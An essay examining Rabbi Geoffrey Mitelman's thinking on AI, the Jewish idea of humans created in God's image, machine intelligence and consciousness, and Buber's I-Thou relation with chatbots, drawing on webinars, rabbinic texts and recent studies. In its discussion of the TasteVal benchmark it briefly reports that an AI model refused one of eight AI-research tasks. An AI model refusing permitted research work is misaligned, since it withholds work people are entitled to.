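# Rabbi Geoffrey Mitelman on AI, human uniqueness and the image of God

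## Mitelman's work and the Jewish idea of the image of God

Geoffrey Mitelman is an American Reform rabbi who works on the relation between Judaism and science. He is the founding director of Sinai and Synapses, an organisation that brings religious and scientific communities into conversation. His main subject is now artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to produce language and which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models bear on the old Jewish doctrine, found in the first chapter of Genesis, that God created human beings *b'tzelem Elohim*, "in the image of God". Many Jews base the worth of every human life on that phrase. If the image consists in something humans can do, such as reasoning, then a machine that reasons seems to weaken the doctrine. How much it does so depends on what the phrase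 means, which Jewish readers have never agreed on.

Mitelman studied at Princeton and at Hebrew Union College, the Reform seminary. He is now an adjunct professor at Hebrew Union College and the Academy for Jewish Religion. In College Commons' podcast interview *Rabbi Geoffrey Mitelman* (2018), he said that about a quarter of American Jews see science and religion as in conflict, and that about 15 in 16 of those side with science, so he starts with the science and approaches the Jewish texts through it. One of his projects funded science programmes in 11 synagogues, chosen from 40 applicants. In *Outsourcing Humanity* (2026), a webinar from Sinai and Synapses, which is housed at the Jewish leadership centre Clal, he said that 75 or 80 per cent of his work now concerned Judaism and AI, and that the central question was what it means to be human. Rabbi Max Hollander, in *Jews are having the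 wrong conversation about artificial intelligence* (2026), complains that Jewish classes and sermons dwell on such philosophical questions when they should ask what it will take to protect humanity.

His known statements on AI span fifteen years. The earliest is a short essay, Sinai and Synapses' *IBM's Watson and "Jeopardy!"*, in which he grants that a computer may become intelligent but denies that it could become wise. He wrote it the week IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show, in broadcasts on 14–16 February 2011 (Information Today, *IBM's Watson Defeats Humans in Jeopardy! Battle*, 2011). He has also recorded a 37-minute podcast on building bridges between science and religion with AI and Faith, a group he advises. He and Sara Tillinger Wolkenfeld guest-edited the Fall 2025 issue of the Reform movement's quarterly, CCAR Journal's *AI and the Rabbinate* (2025), and wrote its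 brief opening editorial, "At the Gates". (Another rabbi, Marc Katz, wrote that issue's article "What Makes a Human".) His January 2026 essay on a television series about a hive mind, Sinai and Synapses' *"Pluribus", Individuality and Mattering*, mentions AI only in a quotation from the writer Jay Michaelson.

The webinar is the fullest of these. Mitelman appeared in it with Andy German, a philosopher at Ben-Gurion University who disagrees with him on some points. Mitelman gives the year as 2026 in his opening remarks, and the webinar's position among the posts on his organisation's site suggests it took place in the first half of that year.

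### The verse and its readings

In Genesis 1:26–27, God proposes to make humankind "in our image, after our likeness", gives humans rule over the animals, and creates them male and female. Genesis 9:6 gives the image of God as the reason for the ban on murder. Sefaria's study sheet *B'tzelem Elohim* prints the verses beside the Reform movement's explanation that each person is equally valued because God made all humanity in this image. That explanation describes a consequence of the image, but neither it nor Genesis defines the image itself. Richard Diamond, in *Understanding AI through a Torah Lens*, lists the usual candidates as intellect, morality, freedom and relationship, and says that Jews have argued over them ever since.

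The oldest reading of the image of God may have been physical. In the Madlik podcast episode *The 3000-Year-Old Idea That Shaped Modernity* (2025), Tomer Persico, a historian of the idea, argues that ancient Israelites believed God had a visible, bodily form. He credits Christianity with moving the image inward, to conscience and reason. The physical reading would rule out a chatbot but perhaps not a humanoid robot. Few Jews would now defend this reading, since Jewish philosophy came to hold that God has no body.

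A second view, which goes back to the twelfth-century Spanish commentator Abraham ibn Ezra, is that the image of God is a kind of soul that only humans have. An article in the Orthodox magazine Jewish Action treats this soul as the most basic of seven criteria of humanness, all of which predate AI, and applies them to LaMDA, the Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers declared sentient in 2022. If Ibn Ezra is right, nothing a machine does is evidence that it has such a soul, because the soul is distinct from behavior. No advance in AI could therefore refute the view, but nobody can check who has such a soul.

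The medieval Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides identified the image of God with intellect. In the opening chapter of his *Guide for the Perplexed*, available in translation on Sefaria, he takes *tzelem* to mean a thing's "natural form", which makes it what it is. In humans, that form is intellectual apprehension, not bodily shape. On this view, a machine that truly apprehended would have what is essential to being human. By apprehension, Maimonides meant a grasp of what is true. This is more demanding than Mitelman's definition of intelligence in the webinar, "trying to achieve a goal of some kind", which a chess program meets without understanding anything. Maimonides's definition does not settle whether something could grasp what is true without consciousness, that is, without any experience of its own.

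Maimonides also did not think that only humans have intellect. According to an essay on extraterrestrial life in The Lehrhaus, he held that the stars and the heavenly spheres are alive and have soul, knowledge and intellect. Rabbi Norman Lamm, a leader of American Modern Orthodoxy, extended the argument to any intelligent beings beyond the earth. Genesis 1:27 says that humans are in the image of God, but not that only humans are. The *Jewish Action* article adds that second claim with the phrase "man, and man alone". A reader who follows Maimonides on the stars does not need the image to be unique to humans, because in his view the universe already has many other thinking things, and a thinking machine would be one more.

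Other readers identify the image with moral freedom. Ish Yemini and Phillips (2024), in *Bereishit*, trace this view to the *Meshech Chochma*, a Torah commentary by Meir Simcha of Dvinsk, who died in 1926. Jonathan Sacks, the former British chief rabbi, held that God is free and, by making humans in his image, gave them the power to be free. A chatbot that declines a harmful request appears to make a moral choice. Its developers trained it to decline, but parents also train their children, so training alone does not rule out a choice. In Diamond's stricter wording, freedom is the capacity to choose even against one's own best interests, and morality includes being answerable for the choice. A machine with no interests of its own cannot act against them, and it is unclear what holding it to account would involve.

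The relational reading finds the image of God in the capacity to enter into covenant and to respond to God and to other people. In a passage that The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *We Are Individuals* reproduces, Sacks applies this idea to Adam, who could see himself as a person, and answer God as one, only once he had responded to Eve as a person. Fluent conversation would not be enough for this, because there would have to be someone there who could recognise the other as a person. Mitelman's own doubts about chatbots concern this point.

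### A human without the ability, a machine with it

Readings that equate the image of God with an ability face two problems. The first is that some humans lack the ability. A newborn cannot reason, a person with advanced dementia no longer can, and someone in a permanent coma neither chooses nor responds. If the image is the ability, these people do not have the image, and the reason Genesis 9:6 gives for not killing them is gone. Maimonides came close to accepting that such people lack the image. Later in the *Guide* he writes that someone who lacks the human form is an animal in the shape of a man. Yet his law code treats killing a day-old child or a dying man as murder, so the protection it gives does not depend on the ability.

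The usual reply is that a newborn has the potential to reason. That covers infants but not people with irreversible brain damage. A defender can go further and say that every human belongs to a kind of creature that normally reasons. This covers everyone, but people then qualify by belonging to that kind rather than by being able to reason themselves.

If a machine appears to have the ability, the defender can deny that it really does, but must then say what real reasoning requires beyond the outward signs. He can add a condition, such as a living body or a soul, but then he gives up the claim that the ability was enough. Or he can accept that the machine has human standing, in which case, Rabbi Mois Navon argues, people cannot go on using it as before. Navon, a former senior engineer at the Israeli car-technology company Mobileye, was among the clergy whom Anthropic, the developer of Claude,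 consulted about how to treat its system. In an interview with the Israeli news site ynet, *People Form an Emotional Bond with AI, but the AI Is Not Alive* (2026), he recalls telling the company that if it believed Claude was human, it was in effect employing slaves. Navon himself considers Claude a machine.

David Zvi Kalman is a research fellow at the Shalom Hartman Institute and a senior advisor to Mitelman's organisation. In his introduction to *The Image of God in the Age of AI*, a 2026 Sinai and Synapses interview with Persico, he uses AI to argue against the whole tradition of such readings. Clergy who are asked about AI, he observes, bring up the image of God within minutes, as if its meaning were fixed. But its meaning has changed along with ideas of God and humanity. If the image is the power to reason or to make moral choices, believers have no obvious reply once AI seems to do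 both. The vaguer claim that humans are special does not help, because fewer and fewer things set them apart. Kalman suspects that the doctrine may be doing more harm than good as a guide for regulating AI.

Kalman's own wording shows a gap in his argument. He speaks of what it "looks like" AI can do, and a follower of Maimonides may fairly answer that AI only appears to do it. But that answer makes human worth depend on an unsettled dispute about machine minds, which is the instability Kalman has in mind.

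Kalman (2024) made his own proposal earlier, in *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, which contrasts the Southern Baptist Convention's position with a Jewish approach that he describes as a hybrid. The Convention reserves the image of God for biological humans, including embryos, and denies personhood to every possible AI. In the hybrid approach, biological humans have infinite value, but humanlike behaviour also counts, so machines that present themselves as people may deserve some degree of personhood. Kalman admits that an appeal to behaviour could be used to dehumanise people with disabilities. The biological half of the hybrid is meant to prevent this, and does so by giving humans their worth whatever they can do. Behaviour can therefore only raise the status of machines. The standard for machines also looks too easy to meet, since a company decides how its product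 presents itself.

### The image as a status

The other solution is to say that the image was never an ability. Another study sheet, Sefaria's *Parashat Bereishit*, presents both kinds of reading: the image as a power, such as reason or (for the twentieth-century rabbi Eliyahu Dessler) giving, and the image as a special status or role that resembles God's. The biblical scholar Nahum Sarna takes the second view. In a passage quoted in Rabbi Andy Vogel's *Jewish Teachings on the Image of God in Humanity* (2024), Sarna calls the human being "the symbol of God's presence on earth", whose very existence bears witness to God's activity and who therefore has a code of conduct to live up to. In roughly the same way, an ambassador represents her country because it appointed her, not because she is cleverer than other people.

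This view gives the answer most Jews would want in both hard cases. Because the status does not depend on thinking, the woman with dementia keeps it, and the machine does not acquire it by thinking well. Genesis 9:6 also reads more naturally this way, because it forbids bloodshed regardless of the victim's abilities.

*Valuing humanity: Judaism must reject transhumanism*, an opinion essay in the Australian outlet The Jewish Independent, insists that no machine, however intelligent, will ever have the mix of qualities that would earn it the status of a creature in God's image. This slips back into basing the status on qualities, so a human who lacks them again risks being denied it, and a machine that has them has a claim to it. The reply works only if God confers the status without regard to merit.

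The status is then only as secure as the belief that God conferred it, and a secular reader has no reason to accept it. How far it extends is open to dispute even within the tradition. In *Tzelem Elokim / Imago Dei / Image of God*, Rabbi Josh Yuter counts the phrase among Judaism's "sacred slogans" and asks whether using it as a basis for universal human worth is compatible with the Torah. The status reading also doesn't address what people might owe to a machine that could suffer. It still seems the strongest Jewish answer to the narrower question of whether a capable machine threatens the doctrine, because nothing a machine learns to do counts against it.

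The one interpretation of the phrase traceable to Mitelman himself fits neither family neatly and does not concern AI. In the 2018 interview with College Commons, he was discussing a psychological theory that the mind is a set of modules that pull in different directions. He related it to the Shema, the prayer that declares God to be one, and to Rabbi Irwin Kula's teaching that the religious goal is integration. Mitelman said that being in the image of God "could also mean that at our core we should be integrated", one as God is one. This interpretation treats the image as a task, so people who are torn in two still have it, though they have work to do. Mitelman offered this as only one possible meaning and did not say whether a machine could take up the same task.

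When Mitelman speaks about AI, he uses other verses. The Watson essay draws on the story of Noah and does not mention the image of God. He does not use the phrase in the webinar either. There he uses Genesis 2, where God puts Adam in the garden to work and guard it, and a comment by Rashi, the medieval French exegete, that the human soul surpasses that of the animals because humans received understanding and speech.

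## Whether humans need abilities that AI lacks

In 2011 and again in 2026, Mitelman discussed what remains special about humans as computers improve. His two answers are hard to reconcile.

### Wisdom as asking the right questions

Mitelman, who had passed the test for the college edition of "Jeopardy!" as a student, gave Watson generous credit in an essay for Sinai and Synapses. He described intelligence as gaining knowledge, learning from mistakes and experimenting by trial and error, which most animals also do. Computers of the time lacked context. A person asked "did you get my e-mail?" usually knows which e-mail is meant, but a computer often returned something irrelevant. Because "Jeopardy!" clues are ambiguous and sometimes misleading, a computer that coped with them would have taken a big step towards intelligence.

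Mitelman defined wisdom as knowing which questions to ask, and wrote that "only humans know how to ask the right questions". His example is Genesis 6:9, which calls Noah righteous "in his generation". The phrase looks unnecessary, and the ancient rabbis asked why it was there. Sefaria's *Bereshit Rabbah 30* contains the dispute he summarises. Rabbi Yehuda took the phrase as faint praise, comparing Noah to the one barrel in a cellar of vinegar that had only begun to turn sour. In Moses' time, he said, Noah would not have counted as righteous. Rabbi Nehemya compared Noah to sealed balsam oil whose scent carries even in a graveyard and would carry better elsewhere. The midrash does not choose between the two opinions, and Mitelman considers it part of wisdom to accept that a question may have several answers.

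After discussing Noah, Mitelman turned to public questions, such as how to reduce global poverty or what governments should do. He argued that, unlike quiz clues, these have no single correct answer, so information and intelligence are necessary but not sufficient. He wrote that readers could "feel comforted" that posing such questions was one of the "uniquely human gifts", without which nobody would have built Watson.

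When Mitelman says "no" to the idea of a wise computer, he is making a prediction about future computers as well as describing existing ones. But his reasons concern Watson, which answered clues that people had written. They show that Watson did not make up its own questions in 2011, but a later machine might be able to.

### Speech and the shrinking definition

In the 2026 webinar from Sinai and Synapses, Mitelman starts from a different ability. In Genesis 2:7, God breathes life into Adam, who becomes a *nefesh chaya*, a living being. Genesis uses the same term for cattle and wild beasts. Rashi explains that the human *nefesh* ranks above theirs because it has understanding and speech, in a remark printed in full in WideTorah's *Genesis 2:7*. A later commentator, Sforno, ties speech to the image of God. In the Hebrew text of Sefaria's *Sforno on Genesis 2:7*, Adam is a living creature that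 does not speak until God makes him in the divine image and likeness.

Mitelman suggests that most people hold something like Rashi's view, and that this is why chatbots disturb them when earlier AI did not. Navigation apps and film recommendations used AI for years without making anyone feel less human. Nobody worries about being replaced by a dishwasher, he says. Chatbots, however, reply in fluent sentences, an ability that people had taken to be the mark of a human being.

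Rashi's comment supports that fear less than it seems to. He was ranking living beings, and his Hebrew phrase for the human soul literally means "the most alive of them all", so a chatbot that is not alive falls outside the ranking, however well it talks. Rashi also names understanding together with speech. An LLM plainly produces speech, but whether it understands anything is disputed. AI's fluency is a problem only for readers who turn Rashi's comparison into a definition, so that whatever speaks well must be human.

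Mitelman objects to definitions of that sort. He compares them to the "God of the gaps", a theology he has a low opinion of, in which God does whatever science cannot yet explain, so each discovery makes God smaller. He says people now do the same to themselves when they keep defining humans as "whatever AI can't do right now".

Samuel Arbesman, the friend from whom Mitelman takes his alternative, draws the same comparison in his own essay. Arbesman writes that tool use, language and the passing on of culture all seemed exclusively human until researchers found them in other animals. Then AI surpassed humans at checkers and chess. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had believed that chess required thought, but said he realised it didn't after the computer Deep Blue's first match against Garry Kasparov in 1996.

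Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. If people define humans by what AI cannot do, every ability that AI gains drops out of the definition.
2. AI will go on gaining abilities.
3. Anyone who wants human worth to hold steady must therefore base it on something else.

Mitelman concludes that "we need a robust theology and a robust anthropology", where anthropology means an account of what human beings are. Drawing a conclusion about human worth from this also requires the assumption, which few people would deny, that a person's worth should not fall because a machine has improved.

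*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin at Stanford. About 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes such as morality, personality and relationships, which the researchers had classed as distinctively human. Contrary to what the researchers expected, they did not give lower ratings to logic or the other attributes that humans share with AI. The experiments predate today's systems, but they suggest that people respond to AI more by emphasising distinctively human attributes than by dropping shared ones from their idea of a human being.

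The forecast that AI will keep improving has held up well, but AI may never acquire some human traits, such as being alive. The argument can allow for this because nobody knows in advance which traits AI will continue to lack. Hofstadter's experience with chess shows the risk of basing human worth on a guess.

The comparison with God fails in one respect, which helps Mitelman's case. God is no longer needed to explain lightning once science explains it, but when a computer plays chess, human players lose only the claim to be the only ones who can. Arbesman responds to the news that AI can write poetry by pointing out that plenty of other people can too. He therefore proposes asking what is *quintessentially* human, meaning the features of human life that people care about most, rather than what is unique to humans. Mitelman calls this "a great framing" and applies it to activities that people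 would want to keep human even as AI gets better at them.

### Testing the 2011 claim

In the Watson essay, Mitelman picks out an ability, says that only humans have it, and takes comfort from that, which is the kind of claim the 2026 argument warns against. He does not mention the essay in the webinar, but he still cares about questions. Citing the psychologist Daniel Willingham, he complains that schools give children answers without explaining why the question was a good one, and he says AI can be "a wonderful way to expand these questions". He thus treats asking good questions as something to teach and keep, with a machine's help if needed, which is closer to calling it "quintessentially" human than "uniquely" human. The claim in the webinar that AI "has no questions" comes from German, not Mitelman.

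How well the 2011 claim holds up today depends on what counts as asking a question. A scientist who designs an experiment is choosing what to ask next, and AI is now very good at that. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the result, and the model then decided what to try next, until it had used 40 hours of computing on a single processor. The 24 human experts, at least two per problem, worked with the same coding agent and the same computing budget.

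Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changed the result. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03 on the same scale. If knowing how to ask the right questions includes knowing which experiment to run, humans are no longer the only ones who know how to ask them.

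The experts were still better at judging what a result meant. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another Claude model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for submissions containing a component new to the research literature. They found none among 540 from the models and none among the experts', so originality of that kind did not distinguish the two groups.

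Mitelman's best defence is that the researchers supplied the problems. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but say they did not measure it. Mitelman's examples from 2011, poverty and the role of government, call for this kind of judgement. Deciding that poverty deserves ten years of a person's work is different from finding the most informative next experiment. The position paper *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) supports him on this point. It calls the selection of problems "categorically different from problem solving" because it draws on what a community needs and on the human wish to understand the universe, which are hard to specify formally. But it also recommends training AI scientists to select problems without outside help, which treats the gap as a defect to repair and does not support Mitelman's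 flat "no" of 2011.

AI agents have begun to formulate their own research questions. In the experiments behind *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents in five consecutive runs came up with questions and carried them through to finished papers, with no research input from people. However, their instructions told them to apply a new technology to a societal problem. In earlier trials, when the instructions named computer science as the field, the same model chose to study caches and document retrieval. It turned to societal problems after the researchers changed one sentence of the instructions. A person had therefore still decided what kind of question was worth asking, and finishing a paper doesn't prove that its question was a good one.

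Whether that division of labour lasts may depend on something other than skill. Poverty matters to beings who can go hungry, and German points out that AI has no desires and no fears. If he is right, a machine has no stake in the answer, however good its questions become. But this changes the claim, which now depends on whether a machine can have experiences and no longer applies only to humans, since a hungry dog also has a stake in where the food is. The 2011 essay is partly right about caring which questions get answered, but as a claim about the ability to ask them, it now offers little comfort.

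### Chosen or given

Calling something "quintessentially human" is a decision about what to value, so no benchmark can refute it. But using that decision to support human dignity raises a problem. For Arbesman, "each of us must determine" our own quintessence, whether that is family, gardening or chess, and he says he does not mean a "metaphysical essence". Mitelman speaks of what "we" want to keep human, which sounds more like a community's decision. A synagogue might decide, for instance, that a person and not a chatbot should sit with mourners. In both versions people choose what is quintessentially human, whereas in Genesis 2:7 God shapes Adam out of soil and breathes life into him without Adam choosing anything.

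In *The Mystery of Human Uniqueness*, Alan Mittleman (2023) distinguishes between being special and being unique. (He is a professor of Jewish philosophy at the Jewish Theological Seminary in New York, and no source connects him with Mitelman's argument.) He observes that a birthday is special but not unique, because it is like other birthdays. Something can be special to only one person, but anyone who calls a thing unique expects other people to agree. Arbesman's quintessence is special in this sense, since gardening can be the centre of one woman's life without anyone else having to think much of it. Dignity is different because it has to bind even people who would prefer to ignore it.

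In the Sinai and Synapses webinar, German takes from Aristotle the idea that a characteristic activity makes each kind of living thing what it is, as playing the flute makes someone a flute player. The human activity belongs to the part of the soul that has *logos*, a Greek word he translates as "articulate speech". It includes learning, making things by rules, acting justly and watching a tragedy by Sophocles. He says this activity is "dictated to us by nature" and that people neither choose nor create it. He blames the opposite view on a change in philosophy that he associates with Descartes, after which people came to see their humanity as a collection of properties to separate, tinker with or discard. A machine can take over such properties one at a time. But if being human is a single activity with many expressions, as German thinks, a machine could imitate many of them without performing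 the activity itself.

German ends with a story from the physicist Werner Heisenberg about a warship with so much iron plating that its compass responded to the ship instead of the earth. The ship went round in circles until the captain steered by the stars, which German takes to stand for human nature. He does not criticise Arbesman's proposal, but the story suggests he might object that people who choose their own essence have only themselves to steer by.

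German's account has problems too. The defining activity has to be one that "only we humans do fully", so he still needs humans to be unique, and his case depends on AI not really reasoning. Mitelman's argument is a warning against relying on that. German also says that "you cannot be human if you're not actively busy being human". Taken literally, this excludes newborns and people in comas, as do the readings of God's image that equate it with an ability. He also says that humans walk upright because they are rational, not the other way round. As history, this is wrong, since human ancestors walked upright millions of years before they had large brains. German may only mean that reason explains what an upright body is for, but Mitelman starts with the science and would want a fuller explanation.

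Alan Mittleman asks whether a claim about human value needs any empirical basis, and says he has no firm answer. If it needs none, everyone could be obliged to respect human dignity even if other beings have the same worth. He also recalls an old Jewish teaching that an emperor stamps his image on coins and they all look alike, while God stamps his image on human beings and they all differ. No advance in AI can make one person a copy of another. But difference alone confers no worth. Mittleman notes that every war is historically unique but still belongs to the category of war. He eventually identifies the mystery of human uniqueness as the capacity to repent, which is another ability, so Mitelman's argument applies to it as it does to the others.

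Mitelman does not say that dignity depends on choice, and his framing works better if it doesn't. People's choices about what to keep human can settle which activities they should go on doing themselves when a machine could do them as well, but cannot explain why nobody may kill a man who can no longer garden, speak or choose anything. A Jewish reader can explain this with the view that God's image is a status God confers. That view fits easily with Arbesman's proposal because neither depends on outperforming a machine. Mitelman's call for a robust theology leaves room for such a view, but he does not offer one in the webinar.

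## Machine intelligence, consciousness and human relationships

At the start of the Sinai and Synapses webinar, German says he will not discuss whether AI is conscious, because he thinks the answer is obvious. He says AI is not conscious and could not become so, and that to suppose otherwise is "a categorical mistake". The usual term is "category mistake", which means describing a thing in terms that cannot apply to anything of its kind, such as asking how much Tuesday weighs. When the moderator, Ora Horn Prouser, assumes he holds the same view about intelligence, he agrees and defends both claims together.

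German argues that people who think AI could be conscious or intelligent rely on assumptions they have never examined. He says they assume that neither consciousness nor intelligence depends on an organic body, that consciousness could emerge from parts that are not conscious, and that intelligence means having a great deal of knowledge. He calls these assumptions "too incoherent to even be wrong" but chooses not to take the audience through the philosophical arguments.

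The assumption about parts seems more plausible than German allows. Every human being grew from a single cell that presumably experienced nothing, so consciousness seems to arise from something that lacks it. German could answer that an embryo, unlike a computer, is a living whole. His case would then depend on consciousness needing an organic body. That is a serious but disputed position in philosophy, and the opposing view is not obviously nonsense.

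Mitelman tends to agree with German about consciousness but pushes back "a little bit" on intelligence. He says people often conflate the two. He defines intelligence as trying to achieve a goal, and says AI has a form of it by that definition, though he cautiously adds "quote-unquote" before the word "intelligence".

### Goals without experience

A thermostat seems to meet Mitelman's definition. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off. But if someone leaves a window open, the thermostat can only keep the heating on. A chess program has more ways to reach its goal, because it looks for a new route to checkmate after each of its opponent's moves, but it can only play chess. An LLM agent, which is a language model that can use tools and act repeatedly, has a much wider range. If asked to fix a software bug, it can read the code, make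 a change, run a test and, if the test fails, try something else. The same agent could also plan a journey.

The definition therefore works best as a scale, where something is more intelligent if it can overcome more kinds of obstacles to reach a goal. Mitelman does not add this scale, but without it a thermostat would count as just as intelligent as anything else.

Mitelman's definition also depends on what "trying" means. People who try usually want to succeed, and mind if they fail. If trying requires wanting, the definition already includes something like consciousness, and German can reply that a machine never tries. If trying only means acting in ways that tend to bring about a result, machines clearly do it, and German has no need to dispute Mitelman's claim. Their disagreement about intelligence is therefore largely about what the word means.

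Intelligence in the second sense can exist without consciousness, at least in principle, since the account of the agent fixing software includes nothing about what the work feels like. Experience can also occur with hardly any plan, as when a newborn has a stomach ache. Until recently people had little reason to separate the two, because the animals that pursued goals most flexibly were also those most likely to have experiences. An agent's success at its task is therefore weak evidence that it experiences anything.

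### The missing Thou

German says it hardly matters in practice whether AI is conscious. He worries more about people who act as if it were, such as those who call a chatbot their best friend or therapist. He thinks many of them find their humanity a burden and want to hand it to someone or something else.

Mitelman takes up this worry through Martin Buber, the Jewish philosopher who published *I and Thou* in 1923. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Buber*, Buber held that in every situation people can choose to reduce what is before them to an "It" or be open to it as a "Thou", and that someone who reduces another is equally reduced. Mitelman's example of an I-It relationship is the one he has with his dry cleaners. He likes them, but he goes to them to get his clothes cleaned, not for the kind of deep relationship he has with his spouse and children. He sees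 nothing wrong with that.

Buber's terms describe ways of relating, so the same person can be an It at one time and a Thou at another. If the dry cleaner's mother died and Mitelman stayed to talk about her, the relationship might change. It would probably change back later. In a passage reprinted in Plough's *A Cat Spoke to Me of God* (2024), Buber writes that every Thou in the world must become a thing for us again.

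Mitelman applies the distinction between I-It and I-Thou relationships to chatbots. People have always had I-It relationships with their tools, so he worries less about someone who uses an LLM as a tool, though he grants that this raises real questions about writing, education and intellectual property. He sees the danger in treating the LLM as a Thou, because an I-Thou relationship needs two partners and "there is no 'thou' coming back to you". He accepts that it "certainly feels" otherwise, but says whether the machine appears human is not the question.

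Earlier in the webinar, Mitelman describes how easily people feel connected to a program. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, imitated a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to keep talking. Mitelman says it had perhaps ten or fifteen prompts, like "tell me more", yet people typing to it thought they were getting therapy. Since ELIZA had no mind, feeling connected to a program is poor evidence that the program has one, but it isn't evidence that the program lacks one either. Mitelman therefore needs a separate reason to think that an LLM has no experience, and in the webinar he offers only his tentative agreement with German.

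People can become attached to machines without any conversation. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, mention that Buddhist temples in Japan have held memorial services since 2015 for AIBO robot dogs beyond repair, and that one head priest conducted them for nearly 900 dogs. Attachment doesn't require a false belief either. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of users' accounts, reports that people gave emotional significance to exchanges they knew were artificial. Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine may therefore do little to prevent what Mitelman fears.

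### Friction and the choice of a listener

Mitelman also has an argument that does not depend on what happens inside the machine. He sees value in "friction" and wants some things to stay a little difficult, including dealing with other people, who are messy. He does not say what that value is, but one plausible answer is that people learn patience and forgiveness from those who are sometimes late, tired or wrong, and get less practice with a companion available at any hour.

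Friction is also a reason to prefer a machine. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and rate what sharing it with a human or an AI would be like. On average, the 1,894 participants expected a human to be 0.71 standard deviations more judgmental than an AI, but also to give 0.43 standard deviations more emotional support.

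In two of their experiments, participants chose a human or an AI listener. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other, told them which it was, and had them exchange text messages with it for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. Yet talking with the AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. The result was similar with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6.

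Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study in which 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Participants' preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. The result fits Mitelman's distinction well, because impersonal use is closer to I-It. It fits less well with his hope that people will come to recognise the value of human contact and return to it. He may be right that people evolved to need one another and will not lose that need, but someone who needs company can still get into the habit of looking to an AI for it instead of other people.

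Trials that measured people's social lives, rather than their stated preferences, give less cause for concern, however. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Overall, the chatbot had no effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with the games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

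People may differ in ways the average doesn't show. Participants who had a stronger desire for social connection were more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. Mitelman is concerned about these users, and a trial of 183 people could easily miss a harm confined to a few of them.

### Voices and faces

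Mitelman thinks chatbots feel human because of their writing. He doubts that people will ever feel as connected in a spoken conversation with AI, because speakers go off on tangents and build on what the other has said. He could mean that talking to an AI will feel less human than typing to it, or less human than talking to a person. He also finds dictating to an LLM harder than typing, since he has to keep checking the words and the spelling.

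The closest test of the first reading is a trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. It found no significant effect of any of these conditions on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the trial did not assign the amount of use, so unhappier people may have used it more.

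If speech made AI feel much less human than text, people should have become less dependent on the voice versions, but Fang and colleagues detected no such difference. This is only weak evidence against Mitelman, because dependence is not quite the same as feeling connected, and a trial can miss a small effect. Shi and colleagues, who found preferences shifting towards AI, probably used data from the same trial. The number of participants, the length and the conversation topics match, and two researchers worked on both papers, so the two results should not count as independent evidence. They are compatible, since people can come to prefer an AI for personal talk without yet seeing their friends less.

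Some of what Mitelman noticed about speech was a limit of the technology. Uberti and Malkani explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* that OpenAI's earlier voice systems used a small model to guess when the user had finished speaking. Guessing too soon cut the user off, and guessing too late made the reply feel sluggish. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, so it handles interruptions better. That weakens the "ever" in Mitelman's forecast. The forecast may still hold on the second reading, because neither Fang's trial nor Shi's experiments compared talking aloud to an AI with talking aloud to a person.

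Mitelman also wants people to spend time together "in physical bodies", where they can see faces and body language and hear tone of voice. He is describing what people perceive in one another and how it helps them build relationships, whereas German thinks that having a mind at all requires an organic body.

Machines can already imitate some of this. Hamada and Gu built Deskmate, software that adds an animated face to a commercial voice AI. It bases the mouth movements and expressions on simple features of the sound, such as loudness, and doesn't recognise any words. The face could therefore look sympathetic even though Deskmate has no representation of what the user said, much as ELIZA's prompts could seem sympathetic without the program representing what the user meant. Researchers can use Deskmate to randomly assign people to a moving face, a still face or no face, but Hamada and Gu have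 not yet measured what difference a face makes.

Even a large effect would not settle the matter for Mitelman, because face-to-face contact is one of the things he wants to keep human regardless.

### Buber's tree and his cat

Buber's *I and Thou* suggests an objection to Mitelman's use of Buber. If a tree that may feel nothing can be a Thou, as Buber holds, it is unclear why a chatbot cannot be one. Buber writes that he can study a tree's colours, its species or the laws that govern its growth while it remains an object. But if "will and grace are joined", he may be drawn into a relation with it, and then the tree "ceases to be an It". He asks whether the tree has a consciousness like ours and answers that he has no experience of that. He also describes meeting a cat's eyes and briefly finding a Thou there.

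The best reply also comes from Buber. Writing about the tree, he insists that "relation is reciprocity" and that the tree has to deal with him as he must deal with it, "only differently". Elsewhere he recalls looking at a fragment of mica and learning something important about himself, but he says the event "took place only in me, not between me and you". For Buber, a person can have a powerful experience in front of an object without being in a relation with it. Mitelman thinks this happens to someone who feels a bond with a chatbot.

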